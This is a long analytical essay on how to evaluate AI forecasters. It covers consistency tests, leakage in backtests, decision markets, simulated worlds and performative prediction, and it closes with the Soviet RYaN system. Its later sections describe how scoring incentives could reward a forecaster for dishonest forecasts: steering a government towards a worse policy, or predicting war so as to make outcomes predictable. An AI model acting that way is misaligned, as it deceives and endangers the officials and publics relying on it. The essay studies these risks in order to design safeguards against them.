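In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. They tested ten logical rules, including that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, that rewording a question must not change the answer, and that if one event implies another, the first can't be more likely than the second. Their measure gives the same gap a higher score when a probability is close to 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event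 and 60% for its opposite score 0.01, while forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.06, though both pairs miss 100% by ten points.

The models of 2024 often failed consistency tests. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded the 0.01 threshold in more than half of the tests on opposites and on reworded questions. Consistency had some relationship with accuracy. Models that broke the rule about conditional probabilities less often had better Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. Consistency on other rules was less closely related to accuracy. For opposites, the correlation was 0.60 on the platform questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where the more consistent models were slightly less accurate. The researchers tested few models and warn that part of the relationship arises because better models tend to be better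 at everything.

Tetlock's human forecasters show a similar link between consistency and accuracy. If the risk is constant and a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance over five years, the chance over 25 years should be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most forecasters raised their estimates too little as the period grew longer. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula and were also the most accurate.

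True probabilities are always consistent, so inconsistency proves that at least one answer is wrong. Analysts can also improve inconsistent forecasts without knowing the outcome. If a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%, the two squared errors add up to 0.61 if the event happens and 0.41 if it doesn't. Changing the forecasts to 45% and 55% lowers these totals to 0.605 and 0.405 respectively. The improvement is certain, but it is tiny because the correction adds no information about the event.

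This helps to explain why Paleka and colleagues did not reliably get more accurate forecasts by forcing a model to be consistent. Their program asked the model related questions and adjusted the answers to remove the possible profit. The model became more consistent on the rules it was corrected for, but not reliably on others. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the tests on opposites and rewording perfectly. In the blockade example, 30%, 50% and 15% form a consistent set, but so do 2%, 10% and 0.2%, and a minister cannot tell from logical rules which set to plan for.

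Consistency checks are still valuable because they can be run however far off the outcome is. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks, which anyone can run now, on questions that resolve by 2028. An agency could run similar checks on its own questions about 2040 and reject a system that fails them.

### Tests on the past

Researchers can also give a model only the information available at some past date and ask it about events whose outcomes they already know. In principle, such a backtest could measure the accuracy of ten- or twenty-year forecasts in an afternoon, but information about the outcome tends to reach the model, a problem known as leakage.

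The choice of test questions can reveal their answers. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a test in 2025 could include the question with a known answer only if that answer was "no". A model can infer this from the test's date without forecasting anything. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known test set, and at least 10% in another, had a similar flaw.

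Search causes more leakage. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) limited Google searches to pages from before each of 393 questions opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important later information, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. One leak came from a database of missile launches that dated from 2017 but whose owners had kept it up to date. Another came from a 2016 article with a sidebar linking to a story about a launch in 2023. Omissions could also be informative, as when a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war.

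The researchers then gave a model different sets of pages for 93 questions on which the answer had leaked. With clean pages its Brier score was 0.242, barely better than answering 50% every time and almost the same as with no pages at all. With the leaking pages it was 0.108. This gap overstates the average effect because all 93 questions had leaks. Leaks were more common for older dates. About 46% of pages contained later information when the search was supposed to stop in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. Tests of long-range forecasting are therefore the most likely to be affected, because they need the oldest dates.

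Cutting off the search doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. Even a faint memory distorts the score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe the effect as pulling an honest forecast part of the way towards the outcome. If w is the share of the distance covered, the squared error falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose a model would have given 40% to an event that happened, but a vague memory of the outcome moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%. Its squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the answer. This leakage distorts scores most where the forecast would otherwise have been worst. Zhang and Stadie confirmed this by training two copies of a model on the same invented news documents, but including the real outcomes for only one copy. In the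 group of questions with the most documents, leakage improved the score about 13 times as much on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest fifth. A government buying a forecasting system most wants it to predict surprises, and those are the events on which a leaky backtest would inflate its score most.

A common check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its training ended than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable, since a model may also do better on the earlier events because it knows more about their background. Four of five leading models failed the check even on questions that had all resolved after their training ended. Better methods compare a model with another that can't have seen the outcomes, or look for a sudden drop in accuracy at the point when training ended. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found a sign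 of leakage in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none in five other models that had looked suspicious, although they could have missed small effects. *WorldReasoner* (2026) takes a simpler precaution and discards every question that opened before the model's training ended. This removes most leakage but also rules out any long-range test of a new model.

Historical language models offer a way round this because they are trained only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes one trained on books and documents published before the First World War. Another, talkie, has a cutoff of 1930. *Introducing talkie* reports that descriptions of later events were increasingly surprising to the model, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, after which the surprise levelled off. Talkie's makers want to use such models to measure how forecasting gets worse over longer horizons.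 Surprise is only a rough measure of forecasting error, though, because a description of a later event may contain unfamiliar words as well as an unexpected outcome.

It is hard to keep later text out of a historical model's training data. According to Luo and colleagues, talkie can name the US president of 1936. Historical models are also weak. Luo's model answered 43% of a set of easy science questions correctly, while a modern model with about half as many parameters answered 77%. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists more recent families, including one with a version for every year from 1999 to 2024, which would suit tests over ten or twenty years. Such tests could show how quickly a language model's accuracy declines with time, but Zhang and Stadie note that an outdated model can't substitute for the one being evaluated.

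### Scoring forecasters against one another

If no outcome is available, an agency can score forecasters by comparing their answers. Under reciprocal scoring, it asks two panels the same question and rewards each forecaster for predicting the other panel's median. A forecaster who believes the other panel is well informed and honest will expect its median to be close to the truth, so their best strategy is to estimate the truth carefully. This gives forecasters a reason to work hard even on a question about 2100. But evaluators can check the method's accuracy only on questions that resolve, and forecasters may find it easier to predict the other panel's median on those questions.

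A forecaster who expects the other panel to be wrong has a reason to repeat its mistake. Suppose an analyst believes that a coup has a 20% chance but expects the other panel to say 5%. If the panel does say 5%, a squared-error score penalizes the analyst by 0.0225 for answering 20% and by nothing for answering 5%. The forecasts of AI progress show how serious this problem could be. If the tournament had judged superforecasters in 2022 by how well they predicted other superforecasters, an answer of about 2% on the Mathematical Olympiad would have scored very well, and an answer of 50% would have ranked near the bottom.

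Peer prediction uses a similar comparison, but analysts report their private evidence. Suppose two analysts study different images of a site that has a 50% chance of being a weapons plant, and each image gives the right impression 80% of the time. If the first analyst sees signs of weapons, the chance that the second does too is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%; if not, it is 32%. The agency converts the first analyst's report into a 68% or 32% forecast that the second will report weapons, then gives that forecast a Brier score, where lower is better. If the second analyst is honest, the first can expect a score of 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for a false one. But if both analysts always report weapons without looking at the images, the score is 0.10, which is better than the score for honest reporting.

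The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a scoring method meant to reward knowledge that most people lack. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give it. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of analysts say that a country has a secret weapons programme, when on average they expected only 15% to say so. "Yes" then scores ln(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, while "no" scores ln(0.70/0.85), or −0.19. The reasoning is that analysts who have seen real evidence will expect others to have seen it too, while the rest will underestimate how many have. A well-informed minority can therefore outscore the majority.

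These methods need judges whose errors are at least partly independent. Two AI models that learned the same false belief will predict each other's answers well and earn high scores without any dishonesty or coordination. The Bayesian truth serum can fail more subtly. If the 30% who suspect a weapons programme all got the idea from the same chatbot, and their colleagues don't know this, it rewards the chatbot's mistake as if it were inside knowledge. Before using any of these methods, an agency should find out where the judges got their information. It should also include some questions that will resolve soon, which may reveal a shared mistake.

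### Worlds that can run again

History happens only once, so nobody can observe how often a given crisis would have led to war. In a simulation, researchers can restart from the same position hundreds of times. If war breaks out in 30 of 1,000 runs, its probability is about 3%, and a forecaster who said 1% was too low. Researchers can also see outcomes that would take centuries in the real world as soon as the computer finishes the games. Tetlock and colleagues call for such simulations because they provide true probabilities and fast feedback. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, mainly to test forecasts of an action's effects.

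Simulations can show whether an AI forecaster distinguishes small risks from very small ones, and whether its accuracy falls as it predicts further ahead. But good results don't show that it understands a real government, because the designers decide how simulated leaders respond to threats, and a forecaster may do well by learning those rules. If the designers left out accidents or misunderstandings, a forecaster would also score better by ignoring them.

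### Questions that never resolve

Suppose a government sends troops to an ally's border and no invasion follows. Officials will want to know whether the deployment prevented a war, and an AI forecaster may estimate that the chance of invasion without the troops would have been 30%. No later event will settle the question. Historians may eventually find the rival's war plans, or minutes in which its leaders discussed the troops, which could make one explanation much more likely. But the documents could not show what would have happened if the troops had stayed at home.

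People's judgments about the risk of nuclear war depend heavily on their general view of deterrence. In Tetlock's 1997 group, people who considered nuclear deterrence fragile thought the Cold War had come close to nuclear war more often (a correlation of 0.79). They also saw a higher risk of nuclear war over the next 10 to 100 years. An AI forecaster's probability estimate may similarly reflect whichever view is most common in its training data, even if its explanation discusses only the case at hand.

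Officials can still have good reasons to trust how a forecaster reached its answer. They can check that the facts it cites are true, that its probabilities are consistent with each other, and that its answer stays the same when they reword the question. They can also look at its record on related questions that did resolve, such as whether the rival would mobilise or accept talks. A forecaster that passes these checks deserves the kind of trust people give a careful historian. But its 30% is not as well tested as a 30% chance of rain, which meteorologists can compare with what happened on thousands of similar days. An agency that passes such a number to a minister should therefore say which view of deterrence the number depends on and what it would be under the opposite view.

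## Forecasts of what a policy would cause

The minister who sent troops to an ally's border needed to compare the probability of invasion with the troops there to the probability without them. Every choice between policies requires this kind of comparison. An AI forecaster can estimate both probabilities within minutes, but someone who words the request in the most natural way is asking for something else.

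### Three forecasts about sanctions

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast, P(Y), gives the chance of an event Y. A conditional forecast, P(Y | X), gives the chance of Y in the cases where X happens, whatever the reason. A causal forecast, P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance of Y if someone intervenes to make X happen. A conditional forecast can link sanctions to a higher chance of war even if a causal forecast would show that imposing them lowers it. This is because governments mostly impose sanctions when relations are already bad, and bad relations also lead to war. The table shows how this could happen in 200 hypothetical disputes.

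| | Sanctions | No sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile relations | 24 wars in 80 disputes (30%) | 8 wars in 20 disputes (40%) |
| Calmer relations | 1 war in 20 disputes (5%) | 8 wars in 80 disputes (10%) |
| All disputes | 25 wars in 100 disputes (25%) | 16 wars in 100 disputes (16%) |

Sanctions lower the risk of war in both hostile and calmer disputes. But overall, war follows 25% of the time with sanctions and only 16% of the time without them, because most of the sanctioned disputes were hostile to begin with. A forecaster asked "How likely is war if the government imposes sanctions?" could correctly answer 25%, which could lead a minister to conclude wrongly that sanctions are dangerous.

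To get the causal forecast, an analyst weights each row by its share of all disputes, which here is one half:

P(war | do(sanctions)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%

P(war | do(no sanctions)) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%

Sanctions therefore prevent 7.5 wars per 100 disputes. This estimate is correct only if nothing besides hostility affects both the use of sanctions and the risk of war. If governments also impose sanctions when secret reports warn of an attack, the comparison within each row is misleading too. A minister who has read those reports can allow for them, but an AI forecaster that sees only public sources may take the sanctions as a sign that the government knows something alarming.

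FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause more than $1 billion in damage, with and without a US law pausing the training of frontier AI by the end of 2026. The forecasts were 62% with the pause and 8% without it. The model put the chance of a pause at only 1.5%, and reasoned that Congress would pass one so quickly only after a severe shock, which would probably involve damage of that kind. This may be a sensible conditional forecast, but it does not show whether voting for a pause would make a disaster more likely.

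The same mixing of causes can also hide an effect. If only 15 of the 80 hostile disputes with sanctions had ended in war, both totals in the table would be 16%, even though sanctions would have roughly halved the risk in each row. Nearly identical forecasts with and without a condition therefore don't always show that the condition has no bearing on the outcome. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, a guide to a tool that makes both forecasts, says they do, but it directs users to a separate mode for choices they control.

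### Decision markets

In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which turn conditional forecasts directly into choices. A government opens one market for each policy, and traders bet on whether that policy would succeed. The government adopts the policy whose market has the highest price and refunds the bets on the others, because nobody will learn whether those policies would have succeeded. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) explains why this arrangement gives forecasters a reason to lie, even under a scoring rule that rewards honesty in ordinary forecasting.

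The problem arises even with a single forecaster and the Brier score. In a simple example, policy A has a 50% chance of success, policy B has a 10% chance, and the government adopts whichever gets the higher forecast. A forecaster who reports both chances honestly leads the government to adopt A and has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives A a 5% chance and reports B honestly, the government adopts B and the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored because the government never tries A, so the forecaster can improve its expected score by steering the government to the policy that is more likely to fail.

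The forecaster's expected Brier score here is better when the outcome is more predictable, so a policy with a 95% chance of success would give it an even better expected score than B. The danger is greatest when the best available policy is a gamble and the alternative is almost certain to fail, which is common in a crisis.

In a market, a trader can also profit by steering the decision towards other people's mistakes. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company picks wind and the trader earns nothing, because the market's forecast for wind was already correct. The trader does better by also claiming that wind has no chance. The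 company then invests in solar, and the trader collects the reward for correcting solar's forecast.

These results assume a forecaster that tries to maximise its expected score. A developer may train a language model to improve its scores, and a government may renew the contract of the supplier with the best record. If the scores come from decisions that the forecasts influenced, either practice could unintentionally favour a system that steers those decisions. Developers can avoid this in training by using only questions whose outcomes the model's answers can't affect.

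Even an honest forecaster's record covers only the policies it favoured, because the government rejects the others and never sees how they would have turned out. If the forecaster wrongly gives a good policy a 10% chance of success, no outcome exposes the mistake.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues' remedy is for the government to give every policy some chance of adoption, and to divide the forecaster's score by the chance that the adopted policy had. They compare the government to an overworked teaching assistant who can mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't mark. If the assistant instead picks a question at random, and gives more weight to questions that were less likely to be picked, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

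In the example of policies A and B, the government could adopt the policy with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other policy 10% of the time. The table gives the forecaster's expected loss under each arrangement, assuming an honest forecast of 10% for B in every case.

| Forecast for A | Policy with the higher forecast | No randomizing | Randomizing, unweighted score | Randomizing, weighted score |
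|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | A | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| 5% (understated) | B | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.54 |

Randomizing is not enough by itself, because the government seldom tries A after a low forecast, and the forecaster seldom pays for the lie. With the weights, each policy's chance of adoption cancels out. The honest forecaster's expected loss is

0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34,

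which is what it would be if the government could try both policies and score both forecasts. The forecaster then does best by being honest about each.

Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can't guarantee honest forecasts unless every policy has some chance of adoption. If two traders disagree only about a policy that the government will never try, they expect the same reward for any given report, so no scoring method can make honesty the best choice for both. But the chance can be very small. If policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B has a 10% chance, adopting B instead of A 10% of the time lowers the government's overall chance of success to 46%, while adopting it 1% of the time lowers it only to 49.6%. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters don't need to know the exact rule for choosing a policy, as long as they trust that every option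 has a chance. However, smaller chances require larger weights. If the government adopts a policy that had a 1% chance of being chosen, it has to multiply the score by 100, so one unlucky draw could outweigh years of ordinary results.

A state could hardly make its largest decisions by lottery. No elected government would want to explain that soldiers died because a lottery picked the policy its own advisers thought worse. Ministers would also be tempted to ignore the draw whenever it picked a hopeless option, and forecasters who expected this would have the same reason to lie as they would without a lottery. States have used lotteries to draft soldiers, but only to share a burden among people with similar claims, not to decide whether to fight. Randomizing is more plausible for small, repeated choices between options that officials consider about equally good, such as which ports to inspect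 or which district gets an aid programme first. It would also give the government direct evidence of these measures' effects, though few of them are strategic.

Chen and colleagues describe an alternative that needs no lottery. The government asks one expert to recommend a policy and rewards the expert according to the result. An expert who earns one point for success and nothing for failure expects 0.5 points from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, and so recommends A. But the government learns only which policy the expert prefers, not how likely it is to work. It also has to agree in advance on what counts as success, which is difficult with sanctions.

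Uncertainty about which options will be chosen can sometimes take the place of a lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a lender who asks people about many borrowers and lends to those who seem most likely to repay. The forecasters can't be sure which borrowers will qualify, so they do best by answering honestly even though the lender follows a fixed rule. A ministry with hundreds of grants to award could try something similar, but a government choosing between two responses to an invasion would find it much harder.

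All these schemes assume that forecasters care only about their scores or payments. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers experts who have a stake in the decision. It proposes compensating them when the decision goes against their interests, which a government could hardly do for an arms manufacturer.

### Tests in simulated worlds

Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions around late 2025 and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. The models did not seem to fully understand what a condition was. Alexander gives no figures, and the experts consulted for the article would not say whether current models are better or worse at this than an average smart person.

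The institute's main benchmark had included related questions from the start. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an original set of 1,000 questions for AI models, half of which paired two events and asked for the chance of each combination of outcomes. Conditional forecasts can be calculated from those answers, but some of the paired events had little to do with each other. The researchers left the paired questions out of the human survey because experts' time was expensive, so there was no human score to compare with the models' scores.

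Simulations allow a better test, because researchers can change one thing and run the simulation again. In a programme called FOCUS, the US intelligence research agency IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, to find better ways of judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently.

Lee, Merrill and Karger applied the idea to AI in June 2026, using the strategy game Freeciv. They took games saved at turn 60, made a civilization a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the games continue. Nine models forecast events in the changed games, first without information about the change and then with it. On average, every model's forecasts were closer to the outcome with the information.

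A separate check on another model, Claude Opus 4.5, is less reassuring. When Lee and colleagues told it about the switch to a republic, its Brier score rose from 0.169 to 0.360, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A meaningless condition left the score almost unchanged at 0.165. They take the difference as a sign that the model responds to what a condition says and not just to the word "if", but in this case the information made its forecasts worse. They call their causal results demonstrations. They also continued each changed game only once, so each result depended on luck.

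Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) removed most of this luck in a larger paper from November, also titled *ForecastBench-Sim*. They replayed each of eight Freeciv games 1,000 times from turn 60 to estimate the true chance of each event. They gave 24 models a written report on each game and asked for forecasts. They then revealed one thing that happened over the next 30 turns, such as the loss of three cities or the start of a war, and asked again.

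When the new fact changed the true chance by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move, and over all 400 cases their second forecasts were no more accurate than their first. The second forecasts typically missed the true chance by about 34 percentage points. A base rate calculated from similar questions in the other games, without the new fact, missed by about 25 points, and no model did better.

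Most of the error came from misjudging the game before the new fact emerged. Someone who knew the true chance at that point and ignored the new fact would have been off by only about 12 points. The comparison with the base rate also puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had not seen how the other games turned out. The researchers mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and specialised forecasting systems might do better.

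These Freeciv questions were conditional, not causal. A civilization that loses three cities was probably weak already, just as a country under sanctions was probably already in a hostile dispute. To test interventions, Lee and colleagues used a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people. On day 21, the simulation vaccinated 25, 50 or 90% of them, which cut their chance of infection per exposure by 95%, and the models forecast the number of new infections by days 40 and 60. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Without a vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat a textbook epidemic calculation based on the same report the models received. The simulated epidemic was also an easy case, because the report included the disease's main parameters and the virus did not adapt to the policy as a rival government would.

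The epidemic scores also mix skill at predicting the epidemic with skill at predicting the vaccine's effect, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. A minister choosing a policy needs the second skill. Suppose sanctions would cut the chance of war from 30% to 20%. One forecaster says 40% without sanctions and 30% with them, which gets the size of the cut exactly right. Another says 25% either way, which would lead the minister to think that sanctions make no difference. The second forecaster would still get the better score, because 25% is closer to the true chance in both cases.

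### Many branches at low cost

The best reason to use AI for causal forecasts is that it makes thorough work affordable. Experts told Alexander that a causal forecast could combine many conditional forecasts, as the sanctions calculation did with four. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. No human panel would forecast them all, but an AI system could do it for about $8,200, at the $8 price of FutureSearch's forecast about colds. According to Alexander, at least one company already tries something like this, but no study shows how well it works.

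The method adjusts only for causes that someone thought to include, and it can also adjust for too much. If sanctions reduce the risk of war by cutting a rival's oil income, then comparing only cases with the same oil income removes the benefit that the minister wants to measure. Someone has to decide which variables come before the policy and which result from it, and a mistake in that decision would affect all 1,024 forecasts.

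FutureSearch has a simpler method, which it calls decision forecasts. It tells its model to imagine advising the decision-maker in person and to forecast the outcome of each option separately, with everyone else reacting realistically. The company says this works if a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. The method has mainly been used so far in grant-making, where all four conditions usually hold. FutureSearch cites its forecaster's record as evidence of quality, but a record on ordinary questions doesn't show how accurate causal forecasts are.

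Strategic decisions often do not meet these conditions. Cabinets and legislatures decide jointly and can take months, they may keep the decisive intelligence secret, and they can lift sanctions later. An agency could run a model on a classified network and give it the government's reasons for considering the policy, so that the model has less need to guess them. The agency should also pass on the model's explanation with the numbers. In the AI pause example, the explanation made clear that the 62% was not an estimate of what a pause would do. A briefing slide with only the two percentages would have left that out.

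## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

An AI forecaster can change events when people read its forecasts, even if it is honest and has no stake in which policy a government chooses. If the public learns that it forecasts a 60% chance of war, investors may pull out, reservists may start packing, and the rival government may conclude that its opponent is preparing to attack. Researchers call this performative prediction, meaning that publishing or using a prediction changes the chance of the predicted event. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, covers both self-defeating and self-fulfilling predictions.

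### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Suppose a rival arms itself in response to a published forecast p, so that the chance of war after the forecast is

q(p) = a + bp.

The chance of war after a forecast p is q(p) = a + bp, where a is the chance after a forecast of zero and b measures the forecast's influence. If a = 0.05 and b = 0.8, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the risk by eight. The forecast is accurate only at a fixed point, where q(p) = p. Solving p = 0.05 + 0.8p gives 25%. A forecast of 5% would be too low, because the risk would then be 9%. Correcting the forecast to 9% would raise the risk to about 12%, and further corrections would continue up to 25%. A forecast of zero would have been inaccurate too, but it would have kept the risk at 5%.

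If b is negative, the forecast is self-defeating. Suppose a = 0.6 and b = −0.5, because a government that expects war takes steps to prevent it. A forecast of zero leaves the risk at 60%, while a forecast of 60% lowers it to 30%. Only a forecast of 40% is accurate, because it results in a risk of 40%. But governments often respond in a single step. Suppose this government reinforces its border only if the forecast is at least 50%, and doing so cuts the risk from 60% to 10%. Then no forecast is accurate, because any forecast below 50% leaves the risk at 60% and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 10%.

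A curved response can have several accurate forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Its readers withdraw their money if they expect one, and the chance of a run is

q(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate. But if the AI starts at 50%, the true chance is slightly lower, and repeated corrections take the forecast down to 10%. If it starts at 70%, corrections take it up to 90%. Two governments that each mobilise when war looks likely could face a similar curve. A forecaster that predicted a 90% chance of war would be accurate, but its record would not show that a forecast of 10% would have been equally accurate and left both countries much safer.

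In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton described how a false rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank, and called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon in a study of election polls, showed that a public forecast can be right even if people react to it, as long as their reaction changes continuously with the forecast. For a single probability, the true chance can't be below a forecast of 0% or above a forecast of 100%, so if it changes continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal at some value from 0% to 100%. The government with the 50% threshold has no accurate forecast because its response jumps at that threshold.

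*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, brought the problem into machine learning and separated two goals. A prediction is performatively stable if it is the best one for the world it produces, which for a probability means a fixed point. It is performatively optimal if it scores best once its own influence on the world is counted. A prediction can meet either goal even if the world it produces is a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) returned to the question from 1954 and found predictors that shape events and still match the outcomes so closely that no practical test can tell the predictions from the outcomes. It then asked whether such predictors are valuable, a question that a minister facing the two accurate forecasts of 10% and 90% also has good reason to ask.

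### How scoring rewards influence

The Brier score encourages honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption outright in a 1956 paper on scoring rules, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. Without the assumption, the expected Brier loss is

(p − q(p))² + q(p)(1 − q(p)).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how uncertain the event is. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first, but one that influences the event can also reduce the second, so it may gain by giving a false forecast that makes the event more predictable.

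| Response | Forecast | Resulting chance of war | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, b = 0.8 | 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| | 25% (accurate) | 25% | 0.19 |
| | 100% | 85% | 0.15 |
| a = 0.1, b = 0.85 | 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| | 67% (accurate) | 67% | 0.22 |
| | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

With the first pair of values, the forecaster gets its best score by forecasting no risk of war, and this false forecast happens to keep the peace. With the second pair, which is only slightly different, it gets its best score by forecasting that war is certain, which raises the chance of war to 95%. The score rewards predictability, whether the predictable outcome is peace or war. The economist and columnist Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites a similar warning from the philosopher Carissa Véliz that the only sure way to know where people will be tomorrow is to force them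 to be there.

In this model, when b is above 0.5, the best-scoring forecast is either 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the accurate forecast. If a = 0.1 and b = 0.8, the accurate forecast is 50% and has the highest expected loss, 0.25, while forecasts of 0% and 100% each have an expected loss of 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) found the same problem in machine learning, where methods that look for a stable prediction can settle on the prediction with the highest loss.

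Weaker influence does less damage. When b is below 0.5 and the best-scoring forecast is not at an extreme, its error is

q − p = b(0.5 − p).

If b = 0.1 and the accurate forecast is 20%, the forecaster gets the best expected score by saying about 16%, which makes the true chance just under 20%. A minister would hardly notice the difference. But if the accurate forecast is 2%, as it is for many strategic risks, the forecaster scores best by saying zero. Saying zero instead of 2% reduces the expected loss only slightly, by less than 0.002.

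Oesterheld and colleagues show that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score. For each rule, there are cases in which the only accurate forecast does not get the best score, and under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate. They ran 948 simulations with five possible outcomes, choosing the forecast's influence on the outcome at random, and found an average distance of 0.10 between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities. That is about the same error as overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven.

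For yes-or-no questions, special scoring rules can make the error as small as the designer likes, but the reward for precision then varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as war, settlement and continued stand-off, no scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) adds audits to a model of the problem and constructs a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation. This solution also covers only yes-or-no questions and particular forms of influence.

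### Whether current training produces such a forecaster

These results apply to a forecaster that chooses its forecasts partly for their effect on its score. Current training methods don't necessarily produce one. Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish between optimising the forecast and the outcome together and optimising the forecast while treating the outcome as fixed. If a developer trains a model on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, and the training adjusts only the forecasts, the model moves towards a fixed point. In the example with a = 0.1 and b = 0.85, its forecast would end up at 67% instead of 100%. If there are several fixed points, as with the bank run, the one it reaches depends on where it starts. Oesterheld and colleagues also find that prediction markets end up close to fixed points if each trader has little weight in the market.

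Training a model on questions that have already resolved gives it no reward for influencing outcomes. The danger would arise if a developer published a model's forecasts on live questions and then reinforced the ones that scored well. Renewing suppliers' contracts based on their scores carries the same danger. With the first pair of values in the table, a supplier whose system always denied the risk would have an expected loss of 0.05, which is better than an honest supplier's 0.19.

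The evidence for this danger consists of proofs and simplified simulations, and Oesterheld and colleagues did not test any actual AI forecaster. For the danger to arise, a system would need to have real influence on outcomes and to learn, from its training or its own reasoning, how that influence works. One probability among a hundred documents in a minister's briefing probably has almost no influence on the outcome. The influence would be larger if markets, newspapers and several governments all followed the same system.

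### RYaN

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a warning system in which the government's fears shaped the evidence it collected. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched RYaN (from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack") in 1981 to detect preparations for a surprise American strike. Officers abroad were to look for signs of an attack, and computers were to help assess what they found.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a formerly top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board for the White House, gives the most detailed account of the computer model. It describes a database of 40,000 weighted elements, based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date. The model rated the Soviet Union's combined power against that of the United States, which was set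 at 100. Soviet experts considered their country safe from an American first strike at a rating of 60 and regarded 40 as the critical threshold. By 1984 the rating had dropped to 45. According to the board, the model was meant to warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. However, the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, and could not tell how much it influenced the Soviet leadership.

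The rating of 45 was not a probability, and no event could have shown it to be wrong. The board suspected that the top leaders found it persuasive anyway, because almost all of them had trained as engineers and the model looked scientific.

The officers' reports had a different weakness. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. A February 1983 telegram had told the London station to watch blood banks, possible shelters and the people who would take part in a nuclear decision, among other things. Moscow was alarmed by the reports it had asked for and demanded more. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, quotes Gordievsky's description of this as "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment".

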